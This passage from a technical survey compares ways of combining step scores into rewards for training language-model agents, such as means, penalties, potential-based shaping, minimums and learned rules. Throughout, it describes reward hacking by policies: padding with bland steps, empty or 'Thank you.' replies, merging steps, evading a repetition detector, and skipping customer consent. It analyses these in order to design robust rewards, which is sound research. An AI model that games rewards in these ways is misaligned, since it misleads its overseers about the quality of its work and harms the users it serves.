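Fan, Pu and colleagues attribute the result to dilution, but this is probably only part of the explanation. If ten scores have a mean of 0.99, their total is just 0.1 short of perfect, so none of them can be below 0.90. An answer with a mean that high can include a low-scoring step only if it has a great many steps. The policy probably also learned to write steps that the PRM rates highly whether or not they lead to the right answer. Bland but true statements about the patient, for example, could earn high scores.

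The experiment involves no tools, and its reward checks only the answer's format. There seems to be no published comparison of tool-using agents trained with the minimum and the mean in which everything else is kept the same. Work on agents does show that a mean can be a useful part of a reward. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to analyse data with code, using their equal mix of outcome and mean step score. It reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two sets of data-analysis questions, and did better on both than the same model trained on outcomes alone. The reward also kept rising with the mix, whereas with outcomes alone it stopped rising and the policy's choices became much less varied after about 200 updates.

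Their mix has a built-in protection that PROSE's mean lacked. Since the outcome (0 or 1) overrides the last step's score, a failed run of T steps can earn at most

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (T − 1) / T = 0.5 − 0.5 / T

even if every earlier step has a perfect score. A successful run earns at least 0.5 + 0.5 / T, even if every earlier step scores zero. So no amount of padding can lift a failed run above a successful one. Padding can still change the order among successful runs, which matters if one of them succeeded by breaking a rule that the outcome check doesn't cover. Wan and colleagues also use an average for computer-use agents, so that longer runs earn nothing extra.

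In a second controlled experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models to give medical advice, scoring criteria for a written answer instead of steps. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by a constant. Each question has a fixed number of criteria, so the sum and the mean rank its answers identically, and any problem must come from good items making up for bad ones.

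Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those it was trained on. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

The paper also measured how the reward changed when the untrained model's answers to 300 cases were edited. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised it by 7.3, so such a reward favours adding trivia over making the right decision.

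Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not change the doctors' score, so length was not the main cause of the decline. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. Letting the criteria an answer met make up for those it missed therefore caused part of the decline, but not all of it.

### Charging for steps

The simplest repair for the sum is to subtract a fixed cost for every step. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, do this when they choose among several runs of a model that answers science questions with web searches and code:

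R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T − λT

Here λ is the cost per step. The same formula can be written in two other ways:

R = (r₁ − λ) + (r₂ − λ) + … + (r_T − λ) = T × (mean score − λ)

The first version shows that an extra step now raises the run score only if its own score is above λ. The second shows that length still matters, because adding steps of the same quality raises the run score when the average step score is above λ and lowers it when the average is below λ.

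The ranking therefore depends heavily on λ. Among the three refund runs, the slow run C ranks first if λ is below 0.61, run A if it is between 0.61 and 0.90, and run B if it is above 0.90. If λ is above 0.95, every step in all three runs lowers the total, so an agent that gave up immediately would score higher than all of them. A λ that suits one judge may also be wrong for a stricter one, whose scores are lower overall.

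With Qwen3-VL-8B as the model that produces the runs, Zhao and colleagues report the following percentages of correct answers.

| Method | BioProBench (laboratory procedures) | Mol-Instructions (molecules and proteins) | ChemBench (chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 61.0 | 37.5 | 60.1 |
| Most common answer of 8 | 64.2 | 42.1 | 64.7 |
| Sci-PRM | 66.0 | 44.2 | 66.2 |

The gain over choosing the most common answer is about two points on each test. The comparison tests the PRM and the scoring formula together, so we can't tell how much the per-step penalty contributed. The runs in Zhao and colleagues' data average fewer than five steps, which leaves little room for padding. The quality of the scores is a larger worry for tool use. Sci-PRM's F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.83 on steps without tool calls and only 0.56 on steps with them.

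A flat penalty also lowers the scores of long tasks that need many steps. If the developer has a reference solution, they can penalise only the calls beyond what the task requires. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) subtracts a penalty for excess calls and allows more slack on tasks whose reference solutions are longer. It counts calls instead of steps because an agent may correctly make three calls at once. In the chemistry experiment, including precision, the share of the agent's calls that the reference solution also contains, was enough to keep the agent within 0.1 calls of the reference number, and the agent always finished. However, a reference solution may not be the only good one, and scoring against it penalises an agent that finds another.

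Another option is to centre the scores so that a neutral step earns zero. For scores from 0 to 1, this means subtracting the neutral score from each step's score. AgentProcessBench's marks of −1, 0 and +1 are already centred, so a harmless but useless lookup adds nothing to the sum if the judge recognises it as neutral. Model judges often mark such a lookup +1 instead, which adds a full point.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, avoid this by never giving a tool call a positive score. Their agents write software and work at a command line, and get most of their reward from the outcome and from whether each stage of the work met its goal. Language models judge whether some of those goals were met, so an agent might rerun the same test several times to look thorough. Programs therefore check each call for patterns such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing,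 and score it −1 if they find one and 0 otherwise.

An agent can't raise its total by adding calls under this scheme. But if tool-call scores were the whole reward, the safest policy would be to do nothing, since an empty run has a perfect total of zero. Penalties of this kind must be paired with a separate reward for completing the task.

### Paying for progress

A more thorough repair is to add up progress, the change in the chance of success V_t at each step, instead of quality. The sum over a run is

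(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_(T−1)) = V_T − V₀

This is a telescoping sum: each value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the end value minus the start value remains. Padding therefore adds nothing to the total, and neither does a detour that lowers the chance of success and then restores it. In the refund example, where the chance of success starts at 0.70, run A gets −0.70 if the money is lost and +0.30 if the bad step was only a typo, regardless of how many extra polite messages it includes.

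A developer can easily break the cancellation by accident, for example by counting negative progress as zero to avoid punishing setbacks. An agent could then repeatedly add and remove the same item in an order, collecting a reward each time it adds the item. The terms also cancel only if both differences containing V_t use the same estimate of it. If each step uses two fresh estimates, each from eight rollouts, the standard error of the sum over T steps is about 0.25 × √T. For 16 steps that is 1.0, as large as the difference between certain failure and certain success.

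Summed progress equals the end value minus V₀. All attempts at a task start from the same V₀, so summed progress ranks them exactly as the end value alone would. If the end value comes from a real check of the outcome, the sum is the outcome minus a constant. If it is a judge's opinion, an agent can still earn reward by persuading the judge at the end that the job is done. The advantage of progress scores over the outcome alone is that each step has its own value, so training can give different steps different credit.

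### Potential-based shaping

Developers often want to keep an outcome reward and add bonuses for single steps, to help the policy learn sooner. Such bonuses can change which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one type of bonus never does. Let s be the state before a step and s′ the state after it, where the state includes everything relevant to what happens next. Let Φ, the potential, be a function that gives each state a number. The bonus for the step is

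F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which training reduces the weight of a reward for each step that it lies in the future. The theorem says that a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. It needs these conditions:

- Every bonus has this form, with the same γ that training uses for the other rewards.
- Φ depends only on the state, and not on which action led there.
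- If runs end, Φ is zero in the final state.

The proof for runs of T steps uses the same cancellation as before. Adding up the discounted bonuses gives

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

because the final potential is zero. Every run from the same start loses the same amount, whatever the agent does, so the order of the policies can't change. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this version for systems that control language model agents, though its own experiments set Φ to zero everywhere and use only the final reward.

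The theorem holds even if Φ is inaccurate. A judge's poor estimates may slow learning, but they can't make a bad policy optimal, whereas a sum of poor quality scores can. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that anyone who adds a language model's feedback to a reward should use this form or justify not doing so. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses progress as the potential and has a language model write a function that measures progress on each subtask. The guarantee covers only the optimal policy. Real training stops well before reaching it, so two rewards with the same optimum can still produce different policies.

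The third condition is the easiest to overlook. If Φ is the chance of success, the last step's score must subtract all the potential the agent has built up, and the separate outcome reward then credits actual success. Otherwise, a failed run that looked promising keeps the extra reward from its earlier steps.

In basic GRPO, the bonuses have no effect when all three conditions are met. All runs in a group start from the same state, so with γ = 1 their totals all change by −Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group's average cancels this change, so every advantage is the same as without the bonuses. If the final potential isn't zero, the bonuses affect the advantages only through that final potential. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives this for GRPO on whole responses, where the shaping reward reduces to the bonus for the final response and the intermediate states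 don't need scores.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, therefore give up the third condition on purpose. They train agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a company's damaged sales database, which the agents rarely finish. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, all eight runs in a group fail in 66% of cases, and an outcome reward then teaches it nothing. Their reward is

R = (1 if the run passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(s_T)

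where Φ measures how much of the work is complete, from 0 to 1. In one group of eight runs, none passed. Two submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of room in the model's context, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. An outcome reward treats all eight alike, while this reward ranks them by how far they got.

A program creates the correct data and then damages them to make the task. Another program can then measure progress at any time by comparing the agent's files with the correct result, so no language model judges it. A part of the work counts only to the extent that the parts it depends on are correct, so an agent can't get credit for easy later parts when the earlier ones are wrong. Φ also falls if the agent destroys finished work. Hu and colleagues tried 14 ways of gaming the measure on each task and kept the task only if all 14 scored zero.

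A passing run earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so a failing run can never outscore a passing one. But a policy that passes less often can still earn more on average. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.125, while one that never passes but always completes 80% of the work averages 0.20, so training would push the model toward the second policy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible. In practice, on a subset of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, their 27-billion-parameter model solved 2.5 times as many tasks after training as before. The new training tasks and the new reward both contributed to that gain.

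## Letting the worst step decide

With a sum or a mean, an agent can offset a serious error by adding enough good steps. Five other rules limit this: the minimum, the product, the geometric mean, the soft minimum and the veto. A soft minimum is a weighted average in which low scores get most of the weight. A veto fails any run that contains a prohibited step.

Letting the worst step decide makes sense when one bad step ruins the whole run, which is the usual argument for these rules. An invalid step in a proof or a refund sent to the wrong account does this, but a mistyped order number that the agent quickly corrects does not. These rules also depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, because one wrong score can determine how the whole run is judged.

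### How much one bad step counts

A common soft minimum is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T

w_t = exp(−r_t / τ) / (exp(−r₁ / τ) + … + exp(−r_T / τ))

The temperature τ controls how evenly the rule spreads the weight. When τ is close to zero, the lowest score gets almost all of the weight and R is close to the minimum. When τ is very large, all scores get almost the same weight and R is close to the mean. In run A of the refund example, the step that scored 0.30 gets more than 99% of the weight at τ = 0.1 and 39% at τ = 1.

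The next table compares the rules on runs where every step scores 0.95, except for one flawed step that scores 0.30.

| Rule | 4 steps, one flawed | 100 steps, one flawed | 100 steps, none flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
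| Product | 0.26 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

In long runs, the geometric mean is hardly a weakest-link rule, because it dilutes the flaw almost as much as the arithmetic mean does. The exception is a score of exactly zero, which makes the geometric mean zero at any length. But programs usually compute the geometric mean with logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so they replace it with a tiny number, and the choice of number affects the result. If one step in a run of 100 scores zero and the rest score 0.95, replacing the zero with 10⁻⁶ gives a run score of 0.83, while 10⁻³⁰ gives 0.48.

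The soft minimum is also useful for training a judge. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes training PRMs for mathematics without step-level labels. For each step, the PRM estimates the probability that the solution contains an error up to that point. A soft maximum combines these error probabilities, which is equivalent to taking a soft minimum of correctness scores. Training adjusts the PRM until the combined value predicts whether the final answer is wrong.

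With the exact maximum instead, the PRM gave a meaningful estimate only for the last step. Its input at that step includes the whole solution, so the last estimate is enough to predict the answer, and training did not require the PRM to learn anything about the earlier steps. The soft version gives every step some weight. It scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first error, compared with 38.1 for the best of five other methods that need no human step labels. A higher temperature helped on hard problems, where solutions contain many errors, but hurt on easy ones, probably because it treats correct steps as partly responsible for errors.

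### Why the product favours short runs

A run of 50 steps that each score 0.98 has a product of 0.36. Run B, the slightly careless refund with three steps at 0.75, has a product of 0.42, so it ranks higher. The geometric mean reverses the order because it is 0.98 for the 50-step run and 0.75 for Run B.

Judges seldom give even a faultless step a score of 1, so multiplying the step scores lowers the run's score a little with every step. This lower score for long runs would be justified if the scores were probabilities of correctness, because a longer run would have more chances to contain an error.

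A run can therefore score higher by leaving out a step, even a necessary one. If the other scores stay the same, deleting step k divides the product by r_k, so the product rises whenever r_k is below 1. The geometric mean rises only if r_k was below the run's geometric mean, and the minimum rises only if r_k was the single lowest score. Zheng's example is a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the third step raises the product by 43%, from 0.45 to 0.65, and the geometric mean by 5%, from 0.82 to 0.87.

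In practice, the other scores don't stay the same, because a judge that reads the shortened solution may give lower scores to the steps after the gap. StrictPRMBench tests how often deleting a step still changes which solution the product selects. It starts with a pool of 32 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem, deletes one step from a copy of one candidate, and replaces another candidate with the shortened copy. The PRM scores the copy, and each rule selects a solution again. A flip occurs when a rule selects a different solution than before.

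The product flipped more often than the geometric mean in all 14 settings (seven PRMs on two problem sets), by an average of 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). It also flipped more often than the minimum, by 10.1 points, and the last score, by 12.7 points. The gap between the product and the geometric mean was statistically significant in 11 of the 14 settings, but its size depended greatly on the PRM. It was 26.7 points for a small reward model that Zheng had adapted to score steps, but only 0.7 points for Qwen's PRM on grade-school problems.

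On the unedited pools, the two rules were almost equally accurate on the grade-school problems too. With Qwen's PRM, both selected 447 right answers out of 500. The deletions left the final answers unchanged, so a flip doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer, but it can produce a worse solution. In 200 cases where the rules disagreed after a deletion, most raters preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 and the product's in one, and had no preference in 84. On unedited pools, most had no preference in 374 of 420 cases.

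The product's weakness therefore matters mostly when some candidates omit steps. Zheng tested only selection, but a policy trained on the product could learn to omit steps. In a customer-service task, it might cancel an order without asking the customer to confirm.

Some evidence supports using the geometric mean for selection. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) chose it for mathematics problems with pictures, reasoning that one misread diagram can invalidate everything after it. They compared five rules for picking the best of eight solutions, with solvers of three sizes. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over five tests.

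| Rule | 8B solver | 26B solver | 38B solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 41.7 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| Share of the solution before the first bad step | 41.3 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| Share of good steps | 41.0 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Bonus for unbroken series of good steps | 40.7 | 45.4 | 54.0 |
| Mean with more weight on later steps | 39.5 | 44.0 | 52.5 |

The order is the same for all three solvers, which makes it more convincing than the small gaps alone would. But the comparison left out the minimum, the product and the ordinary mean. When Zhang and colleagues compared those three, the mean and the minimum were practically tied.

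### Errors that later steps can repair

Jia and colleagues state the assumption behind the weakest-link idea, which is that once a solution contains an error, every continuation of it contains that error too. This follows from the definition of a proof as long as the solver never goes back to correct itself, and their main analysis considers only solvers of this kind.

The assumption also holds for irreversible actions and safety limits. After an agent has deleted the only copy of a file or emailed a customer's data to the wrong person, no later step can make the run a good one. If the rule is never to read patients' records without permission, an agent that does so has broken it, however good its later work is.

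Most errors in tool use can be corrected. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, describe an agent that had to number the rows of a spreadsheet. It typed the first two numbers and tried to fill in the rest by dragging, but it missed the handle and opened an unrelated menu. It closed the menu, tried again and filled the column. Their judge scored the two misdirected clicks as 0, so the minimum and the product of the step scores are also 0, as if the agent had ruined the spreadsheet.

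A milder score for the error would help only partly. Qiu and colleagues give 0.5 to an error that can still be corrected, so the run's minimum is 0.5 whether or not the agent corrects it. A developer who wants to use the minimum could instead have the judge score each step after the run has ended and count only errors left uncorrected. The judge would then have to follow each error through the rest of the run, and Fan and colleagues found that weaker judges fail at this.

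### The cost of false flags

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that a faultless run of T steps contains at least one false flag is

1 − 0.95^T

The chance of at least one false flag is 40% for a run of 10 steps and 92% for a run of 50. If one flag is enough to give a run a low score, nearly all long runs get a low score, including the good ones. The table also covers runs with one real error, assuming the judge catches such errors 80% of the time.

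| Steps | Faultless runs with a flag | Runs with one real error and a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 87% |
| 50 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A flag is still strong evidence about whether a 10-step run is good, but it is very weak evidence for a 50-step run, even though the judge is just as accurate. For 95% of faultless 50-step runs to have no false flags, the judge could wrongly flag only about one sound step in a thousand.

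Current judges fall far short of that. On one test of computer use, Shang and colleagues' judge rejected 11.5% of the actions that people had labelled as good. At that rate, at least one false flag would appear in 71% of faultless 10-step runs and 97% of faultless 30-step runs, the maximum length in their training. On another test, where people had labelled every step, only 31% of the steps that the judge flagged were errors.

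The same problem arises when scores are continuous. If sound steps score 0.80 on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.10, the expected minimum is 0.70 for four steps, 0.65 for ten and 0.58 for fifty. So the minimum also favours short runs, though much less than the product does.

A judge's mistakes often cluster, for example because it misunderstands one task. Then fewer faultless runs contain a false flag than the formula suggests, but those that do may contain several. A developer can also require two judges to agree before a flag counts. If their mistakes were independent, the rate of false flags per step would fall from 5% to 0.25%, and the share of faultless 50-step runs with a false flag would fall from 92% to 12%. But this rule would catch only 64% of the agent's real errors, and two language models probably share many mistakes.

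### Vetoes

A veto avoids much of this problem if a program can check the prohibited act exactly. Unlike a veto, a fixed penalty can also leave the agent better off breaking the rule. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and cancelling an order without the customer's consent subtracts 0.2. If some customers never reply, cancelling without asking might raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points. The agent then gains 0.3 on average and loses 0.2, so training teaches it to break the rule.

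With a veto, a run that breaks the rule gets no credit for succeeding. It should also score lower than an ordinary failure, because if both score 0, an agent that is likely to fail anyway has nothing to lose by cancelling without consent.

*Agent World Model* (2026) uses a veto to train tool-using agents with GRPO. If a tool call has the wrong format, the run ends immediately with a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward depends on the outcome. Ending the run early saves computing time, but the policy gets no training in recovering from malformed calls. That is acceptable for format errors, which a trained model should rarely make, but it would be a serious drawback if a wrong search term also ended the run.

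*Guided by Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to reason with tools, using reward conditions applied in sequence. The answer counts only if the format is valid, and a reward model's score for the quality of the run counts only if the answer is right. This protects against the padding problem of the mean, but a badly conducted run can still earn the reward for a right answer.

### Training on the minimum

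*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of training with a weakest-link rule. It introduces PURE, a method for training language models on step scores in mathematics. Developers had long selected solutions by their minimum step score, while reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards. Cheng and colleagues argue that this mismatch is the main reason training on step scores so often goes wrong.

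In reinforcement learning, the return of a step is the reward that training attributes to it, and normally this is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. PURE replaces the sum. Let step w have the lowest score in the solution. The return of step t is then

G_t = r_w if t ≤ w

G_t = 0 if t > w

The worst step and all steps before it get the lowest score, on the grounds that the earlier steps led to the worst one. Later steps get zero because they don't affect the minimum.

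To implement this without changing the rest of the training code, PURE multiplies each score by its soft-minimum weight:

r*_t = w_t × r_t

The code then sums the new rewards r* as usual. When the temperature is close to zero, r* equals the lowest score at the worst step and zero at every other step, so the sum from any step onward equals the return above.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from their training. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry it out. The step scores determine the exact minimum and the returns at τ = 0.1, the training temperature.

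| Step | Score | Return with the sum | With the exact minimum | With PURE, τ = 1 | With PURE, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
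| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the sum, training on this wrong solution makes the planning steps more likely and the attempt to solve the problem less likely. With PURE, every step becomes less likely, leaving aside the baseline that training subtracts. Cheng and colleagues point out that the largest reduction falls on step 5, the first wrong step, which is true at τ = 1, the value they used for the illustration. At τ = 0.1, steps 1 to 5 get the same return, so training discourages the good planning steps as much as the first error. PURE therefore improves on the sum by keeping the return within the range of a single score and by not rewarding a bad solution for its good beginning, rather than by finding the wrong step.

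The experiments used about 8,000 competition problems and a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on summed scores collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum score was stable for more than 200 updates. At about update 270, the policy began to hack the reward, and its step scores rose while its answers became much worse.

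Cheng and colleagues also trained some policies with only a reward for correct answers, and others with step scores on every problem plus a reward for correct answers on a tenth of them. The table shows the average over the five tests for the best saved version of each model.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
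| True answers for all problems | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus true answers for a tenth | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The mixture did best with all three models. Its biggest lead, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions, where the mixture scored 82.5% and both alternatives scored 60%. On the other four tests, the mixture averaged 46.0%, step scores 45.4% and true answers 45.3%. Step scores more clearly sped up training, since policies that used them needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

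With Qwen2.5-7B, a temperature of τ = 0.1 gave 45.6%, while 0.01 and 1 both gave 42.8%. Most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.01 comes from about four questions in two small tests, so this is weak evidence that a soft minimum trains better than an almost exact one.

### Three ways to cheat

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking, each with its own cause.

**Only thinking.** One policy, asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, wrote seven steps about which identities to use. The last step said to add up the results, but the policy never put in any numbers. This happened because the step scores were summed. The PRM tends to score planning steps higher than calculations, which can be wrong, and summing the scores widens this gap.

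The program splits solutions into steps at blank lines, and one policy stopped writing them, so its whole solution counted as one step. It answered a geometry problem in a single block of text, giving √545 for a length that is 30. Cheng and colleagues blame the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. In an early version, the baseline was the average reward per step in other solutions, and training subtracted it once for every step. Suppose it is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.5. A solution with two steps keeps 0.3, while one with eight steps gets −0.3. Cheng and colleagues replaced this baseline with one that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

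After long training on step scores alone, the policies answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless opening an acceptable score. If the reply ends there, the PRM has no later step to mark down for the missing solution. This was the hack at update 270, and it eventually appeared in every run that used only step scores.

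Taking the minimum step score does not prevent empty replies, because a reply with only one step has a high minimum if that step scores well. A reward for the right answer discourages empty replies, at least on problems the policy can answer correctly. PROSE, whose medical policy improved under the minimum, used a simpler safeguard and gave no reward to replies without a valid answer.

Ground-truth answers don't prevent every failure either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in the mixture, training collapsed at update 365. Some long, highly repetitive solutions had reached the right answer, and within five updates the policy learned to repeat itself. Treating solutions as wrong when a detector found repetition didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words that the detector missed.

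### The same method with other judges

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reran PURE's code with two other PRMs. Both used the same language model and the same mathematics solutions. One was trained on PRM800K's human labels, like the PRM of Cheng and colleagues. The other was trained without labels, using a language model's judgments of many solutions at once.

With the human-labelled PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began producing empty or nearly empty replies in fewer than 50 updates, much sooner than in the original experiment. The PRM gave a reply containing only a line break a score of about 0.65. The rerun used twice the learning rate that Cheng and colleagues report for step scores alone, which may have sped up the collapse. But with the PRM trained without labels, the same policy completed all 532 updates at the same learning rate with no sign of hacking, and did slightly better on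 three tests than a policy trained on true answers.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did hack that second PRM, at about update 100, but in a milder way: it wrote one correct step and stopped. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it replied only that the absolute value leads to two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3. The PRM scored this step 0.99. Because the reward was the lowest step score, further steps could lower it but not raise it, so the policy had no incentive to continue.

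To learn why the two PRMs led to different hacks, the paper trained another PRM in the same way as the human-labelled one, but with labels from the PRM that had learned without step labels. With this new PRM, the policy no longer gave empty replies but wrote its whole solution as one long step, even though the code already had PURE's improved baseline. So the baseline isn't the only possible cause of giant steps. Another is that dividing a solution into steps creates more scores, any of which could be the lowest.

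The rerun also casts doubt on the benefit of rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems. Doing so did not reliably improve the results or delay the hacking, and with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the human-labelled PRM, hacking began earlier. Together, the two studies show that using the minimum can keep training stable for hundreds of updates, but how long depends heavily on the judge.

### What tool-using agents might learn

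All of this training evidence comes from mathematics or medical questions, so we mostly have to infer what tool-using agents would learn from the minimum.

Short runs are the safest prediction, because

min(r₁, …, r_T, r_(T+1)) ≤ min(r₁, …, r_T)

Adding a step can lower the minimum score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so a policy can protect its score by taking fewer steps. The hacked mathematics policies did this. An agent could do the same by stopping after one harmless lookup, or by putting a whole task into a single script so that the judge has only one step to score. An outcome reward would discourage stopping early, but not using a single script.

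Scoring a run by its worst step would also likely make an agent cautious and less willing to explore. On AgentProcessBench's scale, a run of only useful steps scores +1, but one neutral attempt to open a web page lowers the score to 0. Trying an unfamiliar tool is riskier because a single failed call could determine the score of the whole run. The agent may therefore prefer familiar actions even when exploring would produce a better result.

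After a serious mistake, however, using the minimum removes the incentive for caution. Once a run contains a step with the lowest possible score, later steps cannot lower the run score any further. PURE's return for those steps is zero, whether the agent repairs the damage or makes it worse. In the version of the refund example with the typo, the step that finds the correct order and pays the customer comes after the worst step, so it earns no credit of its own. None of the experiments measured whether policies trained this way act less cautiously after an error or stop attempting repairs.

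The closest evidence on tool use comes from *ASTRA* (2026), which trained agents on tasks with several parts. It compared rewards based on recall, the share of required parts that the agent completes, and precision, the number of completed parts divided by the number of tool calls. When precision alone was the reward, the number of turns per run dropped sharply because the agents avoided calling tools.

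Precision is not a weakest-link rule, but it has a similar effect on exploration, since a call that completes nothing can only lower the score. An agent that completes one of four parts with a single call has perfect precision. One that completes all four with six calls has a precision of only 0.67. ASTRA's final reward combines the two quantities as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

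This gives the first agent 0.40 and the second 0.80. With this reward, the agents neither stopped using tools nor kept making more calls. A developer who trains an agent on the minimum would probably need to balance it with a similar reward for the part of the task the agent completes.

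## Learning the aggregation rule from data

With a fixed rule, the developer decides in advance how much one bad step should count. A developer who already has many runs of known quality can fit the rule to them instead. There are three main ways to do this.

| Design | Input | Training target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted step rewards | Pairs of runs | Which run people prefer | A reward for each step, which add up to the run score |
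| Small model on scores | A few scores that describe the run | Whether the run succeeded | A run score |
| Judge with a rubric | The whole run and a list of weighted criteria | Which of two runs is better | A run score |

### Fitting step rewards to people's choices

The oldest design keeps the sum and learns the scores that go into it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents for video games and simulated robots by showing people two short stretches of behaviour and asking which was better. A model r̂ assigns a reward to every step, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two totals into the probability that a person prefers one stretch to the other. Training makes people's actual choices as likely as possible by minimising

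loss = −log σ(total r̂ of the preferred stretch − total r̂ of the other)

The model learns step rewards from people's preferences between whole runs, without step labels. If people consistently prefer runs in which the agent asked before cancelling an order, the model can fit those preferences by giving a higher reward to asking or a lower one to cancelling without consent.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a cycle that developers repeat: the policy produces runs, people compare pairs of them, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new rewards. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), people may need to give only about one judgment for every 100 actions the agent takes. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs on which several reward models disagreed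 most.

Adding up the rewards assumes that people give every step equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped this assumption. Their model gives each step a reward that depends on everything up to that step, and a weight that depends on the whole stretch:

R = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_T r̂_T

The weights add up to 1, so R is a weighted mean. The soft minimum is also a weighted mean, but it always gives the most weight to the lowest scores. A learned rule can give the most weight to whichever moments best explain people's choices.

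Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, using preferences from real people. The table shows the trained policies' average scores, with the true task reward for comparison.

| Tasks | Equal weights, current step only | Recurrent network that reads earlier steps | Learned weights and earlier steps | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
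| Robot arms | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gains are large in the mazes and small for the robot arms. The models also differ in their type of network, so the weights may not account for all of the gains. The method uses the weights when fitting the rewards r̂ but not when training the policy. The policy could therefore pursue a step with a large reward even if that reward hardly affected the fit because the step's weight was tiny.

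Totals also leave the single rewards partly undetermined. If two steps always occur together, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 fit the data exactly as well as 0.1 and 0.9. One remedy is to compare similar steps across different runs. *SPRM* (2026) finds the steps in other runs that most resemble a given step and computes

δ = success rate of the runs with similar steps − success rate of all runs

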